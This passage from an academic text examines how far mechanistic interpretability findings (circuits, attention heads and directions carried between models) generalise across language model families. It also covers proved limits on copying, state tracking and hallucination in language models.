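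## Comparing circuits and learned directions across model families

Researchers who find a circuit in one language model usually hope to learn something about other models. They then have to decide which models the first one represents, and what would count as "the same" circuit in another model. Trott discusses both problems. A study of GPT-2 could be about versions of GPT-2 trained with other random seeds, transformers of a similar size or language models in general, and authors find it hard to specify which. Existing models are not a random sample of any of these populations, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented among the people studied.

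Trott distinguishes five respects in which the components of two networks may correspond: function, timing in training, position, relations to other components, and geometry, meaning the region they occupy in the space of weights or activations. A match in position may mean the same layer or only the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network. He considers only a match in function strictly necessary. The other four allow finer comparisons, for instance between two heads that do the same job but form at different times. Induction heads match across models in function, timing, relations and relative position. A claim that two models share a circuit is incomplete without a statement of the respects in which the circuits match.

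### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested this scheme on one of the simplest components, an attention head that attends mainly to the preceding token. Such heads perform the first step of induction in transformers. He measured how much each head attended to the preceding token while the network processed ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He repeated this at 16 points in training for 36 Pythia networks, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

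At all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest-scoring head of every model accounted for 95 percent of the variance. In larger models, the behaviour developed slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

The position of these heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and their positions in models of different sizes had little in common beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. It is therefore a good generalisation that Pythia models develop a previous-token head after about 1,000 steps, but a poor one that the head is in layer 3.

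Trott deliberately chose an easy case, since all 36 networks share a basic design and training data. Findings that did not generalise here would be unlikely to generalise anywhere. He identified the heads only by where they attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment shows that they match in timing but not whether they match in function.

### Concentrated and spread-out circuits

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, drew a bolder conclusion from comparing three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The two families use different kinds of attention. An attention head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token it can attend to. All three are lists of numbers inside the network, so these keys and values are different from the paired tokens of the recall task. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding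 value the head retrieves.

Pythia uses *multi-head attention*, in which every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 saves memory by using *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two of these sets.

Venkatesh tested models on three tasks. In name tracking, the model completes a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". In the induction task, it continues a repeated sequence of random tokens, and in factual recall it completes statements such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80 percent. The table gives the number of ablations this took. The last two columns are both for factual recall, the first covering the facts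 that each model knew and the second the easier facts that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Name tracking | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

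Near 1.5 billion parameters, disabling induction took 22 ablations in Pythia and six in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. All six models could do the name-tracking task before the ablations, so the difference between their circuits appears only when a researcher removes heads, as with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition.

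The smallest Pythia model was an exception to the claim that language models can do induction. Its predictions of the repeated token were worse than random guessing, and ablating 20 heads made no meaningful difference. Yet one of its heads scored 0.67 for attention to the position that induction requires, not far below the scores of heads in the successful models. This is a good reason not to infer a head's function from its attention pattern alone.

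The Pythia results also depend heavily on the inputs. In Pythia-6.9B, four ablations were enough for all the facts it answered correctly, but the easier facts required 93. Even for a single model, a claim about the number of heads in a circuit needs to specify the inputs.

The evidence doesn't establish that grouped-query attention causes the concentration, because the two families also differ in training data, training procedure and tokenisation, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The factual prompts differed too, since Pythia had to complete a sentence and Qwen2.5 had to answer a question.

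Counting ablations may also exaggerate the contrast. Venkatesh notes that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set serves six query heads, so six ablations could affect as many as 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads Venkatesh had to ablate in Pythia-1.4B.

For name tracking and factual recall in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first layer (layer 0). Every later layer depends on its output, so ablating a head there might impair almost any task. Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers as a control and found no such harm, but this does not show that the first-layer heads are specific to these tasks. A better control would measure how the ablated model performs on unrelated text.

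For factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Venkatesh's table gives one ablation, but the text gives both one and eight. Eight would fit better with Venkatesh's finding that ablating this model's whole first layer lowered its accuracy by only 36 percent.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report the opposite contrast. They ablated single heads at three depths in six models and recorded how often the answer changed on 30 problems the model had solved. Ablating the most influential head changed 43 to 63 percent of the answers in the four models they classified as multi-head, but 20 percent in the two they classified as grouped-query. On these figures, grouped-query models depend less on any one head.

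However, the classification is doubtful because Venkatesh lists Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the 63 percent effect, as a grouped-query model. If Venkatesh is right, the largest single-head effect occurred in a grouped-query model, and Usama and Chang's contrast does not hold. The two studies also used different tasks and measures. Together they give no firm reason to believe that grouped-query attention makes circuits more or less concentrated.

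### What three models can show

Suppose that all three Qwen2.5 models really do have concentrated circuits. If a fraction p of all grouped-query models were exceptions, the chance of finding no exception among three independently chosen ones would be (1 − p)³. This chance is 5 percent when

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

If a finding holds in all three models tested, the exception rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it holds in nine out of nine, the upper limit is 28 percent. A researcher would need 29 models without an exception to bring the limit below 10 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. No finite sample brings it to zero, so sampling alone cannot establish a strict generalisation about an open-ended class such as "all transformers".

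The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. The three Qwen2.5 models have the same developer and probably much of the same training data, so testing all three may provide little more evidence than testing one. Models trained from different random seeds are much closer to independent, but testing more seeds of Pythia-70M would provide no direct evidence about Qwen.

### Circuits that depend on the method

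Two models may also appear to have different circuits because researchers used different methods to find them. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) applied six search methods to the smallest version of GPT-2 and the name-tracking task. Earlier research had identified 15 attention heads that carry out this task. Three closely related methods each ranked nine or ten of these heads among their top 15 components.

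A fourth method, contextual decomposition, had found none of them. Twelve of its top 15 components were instead layers that sit between the attention heads and process each token separately. Its circuit still recovered 89 percent of the behaviour when the researchers restored the activations of the selected components, and all of it when they switched everything else off. As with Méloux and colleagues' small networks, more than one explanation passed the tests. If one team used contextual decomposition on GPT-2 and another used a different method on Pythia, they might report a difference between the models that was actually caused by the methods.

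Seth and colleagues also applied a single method to models from six families. Restoring the selected components recovered at least 91 percent of the name-tracking behaviour in every family. But with all other components switched off, the circuit kept only 24 percent of the behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 100 percent in Phi-2. The method therefore finds components that matter for name tracking in all six models, but in some models they leave out much of the mechanism.

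### Heads whose role does not carry over

Comparing heads by function assumes that each head has a stable function within its own model. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this assumption in three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks covered arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times.

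Researchers often say that a head performs a computation if ablating it damages the task, a probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a harder test, moving the head's activation into a different prompt. If a head carries the instruction to add, putting its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

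In the Qwen model, ablating five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.15. The reduction on other kinds of task was at most 0.486, equivalent to multiplying by about 0.62. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82 percent of the reduction on clock-time problems. By the usual standards, this head has a clear role in calculating with clock times.

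Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding increase was 1.338 when the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The head was therefore carrying broad information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

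None of the heads Quirke tested this way carried a computation cleanly from one prompt to another. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that the method misses some transferable states. The method did recover a known transferable state when the prompt did not already specify a task. But when Quirke trained small networks to follow an explicit cue to add or subtract, the method found a compact state in only one of three seeds that could override the cue.

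The leading head in the clock-time example was the first head of the first layer. Venkatesh found that the same head was the most important for recalling facts in Qwen2.5-7B. It may well supply something that many tasks need, so calling it a clock-time head or a fact head would be misleading. If ablating a head in another model also worsened performance on clock-time problems, that would not be enough to show that the two heads do the same job.

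### Carrying directions between models

Directions are easier to compare than circuits, because researchers can test whether a direction from one model still works in another. To do this, they first need a map that converts the activations of one model into those of the other, because the two models may have different numbers of dimensions. Even when the numbers are equal, the first dimension in one model has no particular relation to the first dimension in the other.

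Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted such maps between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with one billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of source and target models, they gave both models the same prompts and used a form of linear regression to predict the target's activations from the source's.

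They used the maps to transfer two tools for reading information from activations from a source model to a target model. The *correctness direction* is the average difference, over 50 questions, between a model's activation for the right answer and its activations for wrong ones. To answer a new multiple-choice question, the researchers chose the candidate whose activation lay furthest along this direction. The *sentiment probe* uses the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. Building each tool required labelled examples for the source model but none for the target.

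Armstrong and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of the target's own direction the carried one could reproduce:

> recovery = (carried − baseline) / (own − baseline)

Here the baseline is the target model's accuracy without either direction. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC, a test of school science, rises from 64 to 85 percent with its own correctness direction. If a direction carried over from another model raised it to 82 percent, the recovery would be 18 of the 21 points, or about 86 percent.

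The table gives average results for several maps. TruthfulQA tests models on common misconceptions. The last column gives accuracy rather than recovery, and the targets' own sentiment probes reached 89.5 percent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Correctness recovery, ARC (%) | Correctness recovery, TruthfulQA (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
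| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts from the task | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |

A negative figure means the transferred direction made answers worse than the baseline. Random directions scored below the baseline on both correctness tests and near chance on sentiment, so the maps alone do not explain the successes. A direction associated with refusing requests also transferred between models.

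The rows differ so much because a regression can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training activations vary. Suppose that the source activations have two coordinates and that the second is the same for every prompt. The regression then has no evidence about what the second coordinate corresponds to in the target. Armstrong and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights and therefore gives that coordinate a weight of zero. The resulting map sends any tool that lies along the second coordinate to zero.

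More generally, if the training activations have a sum of squares s² along one of their main axes, ridge regression keeps a share s²/(s² + λ) of that axis, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues combine these shares into a *coverage* score c, between 0 and 1, for the whole tool. They prove that if the two models are related linearly on the prompts in question, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

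> sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the pair of models and the tool. With complete coverage, the angle is zero. With κ = 1, the bound is about 55° at a coverage of 0.58 and 34° at 0.83. These were the coverage scores for the ARC direction before and after the researchers added prompts from the task.

The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to activations for a question followed by a candidate answer, and activations for questions alone hardly vary in the way that separates right answers from wrong ones. The claim should therefore require that the tool be fitted on data that cover the activations it is applied to, rather than on data about the same subject.

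Coverage also explains an apparent exception, the earlier finding by some of the same researchers that maps between models fail on new domains. In the new study, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative R² means the map did worse than always predicting the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47. The earlier failures came from applying maps beyond their training data, so they do not show that the models represent the domains in unrelated ways.

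The generalisation that directions carry over is much better supported when coverage is one of its conditions, but it still holds only ceteris paribus. The theorem has no exceptions, but it assumes that the two models are linearly related, which may not be true of a new pair. The ARC results exclude Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B as targets because their own correctness directions either lowered their accuracy or barely improved it. The 110 pairs also come from only 11 models, and when Armstrong and colleagues allowed for this overlap, their uncertainty intervals became two to three times wider. For ARC recovery with task prompts, the interval runs from 66 to 101 percent.

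Successful transfer shows that two models contain the same information in corresponding forms, but not that both use it. Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to change behaviour. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly and tested them on other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from the activations changed only 1.5 percent of answers to the five problems that all the models had solved, and 5.5 percent in a larger set that most models had solved. A direction may therefore be present in many models without causing the behaviour it helps to predict.

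### Differences between seeds as rotations

The simplest relation between the activations of two networks would be a rotation, which turns the whole space without changing distances or angles. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that transformers that differ only in their seed compute the same function in rotated coordinates. If so, they would differ like two maps of the same city, one printed with north at the top and the other with east. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this would be mere variation and not multiple realisation.

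McCann tested the claim on a small transformer trained to track nested brackets and on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. The main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds the activation from them. An autoencoder trained on one seed rebuilt another seed's activations very badly. At most layers of Pythia-70M, it did worse than always outputting the average activation. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of networks at each layer, the autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

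The rotations were very large, about the size expected of random ones. A random rotation in d dimensions differs from no rotation by about √(2d), measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between matrix entries. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, this is √1024 = 32. McCann found an average of 31.99, so the orientation of the space seems to vary almost completely at random from one seed to another.

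Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears, because an autoencoder can also reconstruct activations that contain no meaningful features. For the bracket model, McCann generated random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations, and the autoencoder accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the noise's variance. The rotation may therefore work largely by matching the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

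A stricter test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation explains a good deal of the difference between seeds, but a large mismatch remains.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each seed had its own autoencoder, nearly all the middle-layer features pointed in almost the same direction as a feature in the other seed's dictionary, without any correction for rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original, so such matches should be rare. McCann argues that comparing dictionaries is misleading because it ignores how the autoencoder reads activations, but that does not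 explain why the dictionaries match.

Whether the claim holds for much larger models is still an open question. A rotation alone cannot relate networks of different widths, so comparing families requires more flexible maps like those of Armstrong and colleagues.

### Whether representations converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. It holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. If true, the hypothesis would give researchers a reason to expect a finding from one large model to apply to another, much as renormalisation gives physicists a reason to expect fluids and magnets to behave alike near their critical points.

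Much of the evidence comes from similarity measures such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). A researcher gives two models the same inputs and compares which inputs each model represents as similar. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a model's activations does not change the score, so CKA can detect a match between models trained from different random seeds even when their coordinates differ.

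Usama and Chang applied this measure to 14 models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike by this measure. Part of the similarity between trained models must therefore come from their common transformer design, and a high score is not evidence of convergence without an untrained baseline.

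Usama and Chang also found more similarity between models on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). One would expect the reverse if models became alike by representing the world accurately. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that there are only a few correct ways to solve a mathematical problem, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

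Similarity was also higher in earlier layers. The average score was 0.875 in layers before the point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but produce their answers differently. They expect findings about the early stages to carry over between models more readily than findings about the later ones.

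These results limit the hypothesis but do not refute it. Huh and colleagues predicted a trend with increasing scale, and a high score for untrained models does not rule out one among trained models. However, Usama and Chang found that the difference between hard and easy problems persisted in two models with about 70 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues also found high similarity, with an average CKA of 0.84 in the middle layers, but a map fitted on one kind of prompt often failed on another. They therefore describe convergence as agreement within the regions covered by the data used to fit a map.

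The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly finds less support for strong universality than for weak universality. It defines strong universality as the convergence of the representations themselves on one standard form, whereas Chughtai and colleagues used the term for networks that share the same circuits. Its reason is that the evidence for strong universality consists mostly of similarity scores that two groups, Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues, found to be fragile in 2026. The evidence for weak universality is that similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across different models, model sizes and tasks.

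How well strong universality holds depends on which differences between models one ignores. If corresponding activations had to have the same coordinates, two Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds would already be an exception. Allowing rotations removes part of the mismatch between seeds, and allowing any linear map extends the comparison to models from different families, on prompts covered by the data used to fit the map. Each step includes more models by requiring less similarity, so the claim that models share a representation means little unless the permitted maps and prompts are specified.

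## Limits on behaviour that have been proved mathematically

Theorems are the best candidates for strict generalisations about language models, because a mathematical proof covers every model that meets its conditions, including models that nobody has built, whereas tests cover only a sample. The conditions matter because a theorem has no consequences for a model that does not meet them.

### Copying with a fixed memory

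Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying for every model that carries only a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. The model reads a text and then receives a signal to repeat it. Its memory can be in |S| different states, and the state at the moment of the signal determines everything the model writes afterwards, so it can produce at most |S| different outputs. A vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L different texts of L tokens. If all of them are equally likely, then

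> probability of a perfect copy ≤ |S| / D^L

The proof is a counting argument. When there are more texts than states, at least two texts leave the memory in the same state, and the model cannot tell them apart. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because it only divides the probability among several outputs.

For example, suppose the memory consists of 16,384 sixteen-bit numbers, or 262,144 bits. One head of linear attention with 128 dimensions has almost exactly this much memory, according to the formula in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026). A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.61 bits, so the memory has room for 16,793 random tokens. The chance of a perfect copy is at most 5 percent for 16,794 tokens and about one in a million for 16,795.

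Jelassi and colleagues placed no limit on the number of weights or the time each update takes. A model could store the tokens one by one, compress them or use an undiscovered method, and it would still have only |S| states. The proof uses only the size of the memory, so Kim's doubt about whether the next realiser will behave like the last does not apply.

The bound applies to random texts. A model with a small memory can still copy some very long texts, such as a million repetitions of one word. Ordinary text falls between these extremes because much of it is predictable. If a model could encode a text in four bits per token (an invented figure), the memory in the example could hold 65,536 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues tested how well trained models copied ordinary passages and the same passages with the words shuffled. Shuffling harmed the state-space model Mamba more than the transformers,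 and even the largest Mamba model could not copy any shuffled passage of 300 tokens.

The larger Mamba models had enough memory for the passages, so the theorem does not imply that failure. A model with b bits of memory cannot reliably copy random texts that need many more than b bits, but whether it copies a shorter text depends on what it has learned. Modern models also have large memories. A single recurrent layer in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid holds about 550,000 sixteen-bit numbers, enough to store more than 560,000 random tokens from the same vocabulary.

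Small changes to the task or the model can remove the limit. If the question comes before the text, the model needs to store only the relevant passage. In a version of this task, fixed-memory models succeeded on texts much longer than those they had trained on. Transformers avoid the limit because the memory available to attention grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that some two-layer transformer can copy text by a form of induction that matches the last n tokens instead of only the last one. This method fails only if the text contains the same run of n tokens twice.

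### Tracking changes with a fixed number of layers

Suppose five balls are in a row and a text lists swaps, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then swap balls 3 and 5". A person can find the final order by updating it after each swap. Computer scientists call such problems *state tracking*, and there is a theoretical reason to think that many language models cannot solve this one for lists of every length.

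The reason involves a class of problems called TC⁰. It is defined using circuits in the sense of networks of simple logic gates, not the circuits that researchers look for inside a trained model. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A problem is in TC⁰ if threshold gates arranged in a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. With enough processors working in parallel, the problem therefore takes a fixed number of steps however long the input is.

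Transformers also work in this way, since each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and the number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every problem a transformer can solve is in TC⁰ under three main conditions:

- The number of layers stays the same for all input lengths.
- The number of bits in each internal number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.
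- The transformer answers immediately, without first writing tokens that it can read back.

Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16, which makes them weaker on very long inputs, not stronger.

One might expect state-space models to escape, since they update their memory one token at a time. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that two common kinds, S4 and Mamba, do not. Both update the memory h with a rule of the form

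> hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the current input and the matrix Aᵢ determines what happens to the old memory. In S4, this matrix is the same for every token. In Mamba, it multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor and never mixes the numbers. In both cases, there is a way to compute the combined effect of many updates in parallel, so the model can do no more than a fixed number of parallel steps allow.

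The five-ball problem belongs to a class called NC¹, in which the number of circuit layers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1989 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the five-ball problem were in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

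The strict generalisation that Merrill and colleagues proved depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do, no model that meets the conditions can track the five balls through every list of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test such conjectures. If a transformer trained on one of these problems generalised perfectly to harder cases, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC⁰.

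The limit also depends on details of the problem. A fixed number of layers is enough to combine rearrangements of three objects, or to determine whether a light is on after many presses of its switch. Tracking a chess game is as hard as the five-ball problem if the text gives only each move's start and end squares, but standard chess notation may make it easier.

### What the theorem predicts for a real model

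Unlike the copying bound, the TC⁰ results don't give a length at which a model must start to fail, because they concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. A transformer may track five balls perfectly through 50 swaps, and one with more layers may do so through 500. Real models also have a maximum input length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens), so the results don't show that any particular model must fail within its limit.

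The proof suggests that longer sequences of operations need more layers, and Merrill and colleagues tested this by training small networks to combine such sequences. In one task, the operations were rearrangements of five objects. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90 percent accuracy on longer sequences, whereas a traditional recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested.

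The same happened with another set of 60 operations whose order matters, although that problem is in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may be unable to solve some problems in TC⁰, or that a solution with a fixed number of layers may exist but be hard to learn. Either way, a model can fail at a problem in TC⁰, so failure at state tracking alone does not show that the limit proved by the theorem is the cause.

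### Ways round the limit

A transformer that writes intermediate steps does not meet the conditions. It can write down the new order of the balls after each swap, so that the next step requires only one more swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, the transformer can solve this problem and any other that a finite-state machine can solve. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the length is not enough to solve problems outside TC⁰. These results concern what some set of weights could do, and training may not find those weights.

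Writing out intermediate steps does not help a fixed-memory model overcome the copying bound. Once the model has read the text, anything it writes depends only on its memory, so these steps cannot restore information it has lost.

Another way to avoid the limit is to change the recurrence. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) made a small change to DeltaNet, one of the architectures in the recall experiments. For each token, DeltaNet picks a direction in its memory and multiplies the part of the memory along that direction by 1 − β. Originally β was between 0 and 1, so an update could shrink that part but not reverse it. Doubling β allows factors down to −1.

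A single number can represent a light switch if each press multiplies it by −1. Sign reversal can also swap two numbers, a and b, because an update that reverses the sign of their difference and leaves their sum unchanged turns (a, b) into (b, a). According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), one layer can then track any series of rearrangements in which each step moves at most two objects, while other tracking tasks need several layers.

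In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) doubled β in their model's recurrent layers. They note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the same kind of layer without the doubling. A claim about what hybrid language models can track may therefore be true of one model and false of another because of a factor of two in the update rule.

Limits on each type of layer in a hybrid model do not necessarily apply to the whole model. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a task in which a model tracks changes to a pointer and then retrieves the value the pointer refers to from earlier in the text. Under the standard assumptions, neither attention layers nor the hybrid's recurrent layers can solve this task in general on their own, but a hybrid of the two can.

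### Two state-tracking mechanisms in transformers

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how transformers track rearrangements when they succeed. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects, and found two mechanisms.

In the *associative* mechanism, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Each layer doubles the group size, so seven layers can cover 2⁷ = 128 rearrangements. In the *parity-associative* mechanism, a fixed number of early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. This rules out half the possible orders, and the model finds the right one among the rest by combining groups as before.

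Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by restoring activations over longer and longer prefixes of a sequence, and by training probes to predict the final order and whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Only the parity-associative models had early attention heads that picked out rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. They found no sign that any model processed the rearrangements one at a time. They caution that their tests can rule out mechanisms but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the proposed algorithm.

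Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the training length and then became much less accurate. With the associative mechanism, accuracy on the final order and on whether the number of swaps was odd or even fell below 98 percent at the same length. With the parity-associative mechanism, the model began to get the order wrong while still getting odd or even right. For instance, if three objects should go from ABC to BAC, one swap away, such a model might answer ACB, which is also one swap away, but would seldom answer BCA, which is two swaps away. Models with the associative mechanism also generally stayed accurate up to longer lengths.

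This fits Fodor's account of exceptions better than most of the earlier cases, because intact models with different mechanisms make different errors. Over a certain range of lengths, the generalisation "Transformers that get the order wrong still get odd or even right" holds for one mechanism but not the other. Architecture alone does not determine which mechanism a model has, since models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models mostly learned the associative mechanism if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not.

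Training a pretrained Pythia model to predict odd or even before it learned the full task switched it to the parity-associative mechanism. But Li and colleagues identified the mechanism in that experiment from the errors, so the experiment isn't independent evidence that changing the mechanism changes the errors. The models whose activations they examined directly provide better evidence.

The TC⁰ limit applies to both mechanisms. Each needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, so with a fixed number of layers both must fail on long enough sequences. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the theorem explains why they share this limit, but their errors differ because they work differently. The theorem does not require failure with three objects, because a method with a fixed number of layers exists for that case. None of the models that Li and colleagues studied appeared to have learned it.

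### Errors in calibrated base models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit concerning how often base models generate plausible falsehoods. The limit applies to any base model, defined as a probability distribution over text, regardless of architecture.

They divide plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training data contain no errors. They then use the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test set for this classifier is half valid statements, drawn as in training, and half errors chosen at random. If the classifier is wrong at rate m, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

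> error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The classifier can be wrong in two ways, and both lead to generated errors. If it accepts an error, the model has given that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements that are common in real text, the model has given them too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the threshold, and most of these will be errors if errors greatly outnumber valid statements.

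Birthdays are a good example, because a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, and nothing else about the person reveals which is right. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 99 percent,

> error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the fraction of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With N = 100 million, s = 20 percent, w = 364 and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues give a method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about s.

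A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and this does not contradict the theorem. Suppose the training text answers nine out of ten questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. The text then abstains 10 percent of the time and the model 100 percent of the time, so δ is 0.9. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is then negative, and an error rate of zero satisfies it. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise abstains also avoids errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models.

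Base models tend to be calibrated because, if δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold would improve the training score. Training therefore tends to push δ towards zero. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning, so the theorem's lower bound on errors may be small or zero for the finished product.

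Kalai and colleagues instead attribute errors in finished products to incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose, for instance, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, then awarding one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. Guessing then improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. The claim that chat models make up facts is thus a ceteris paribus generalisation that depends on how developers train and grade them, whereas the bound for base models is strict.

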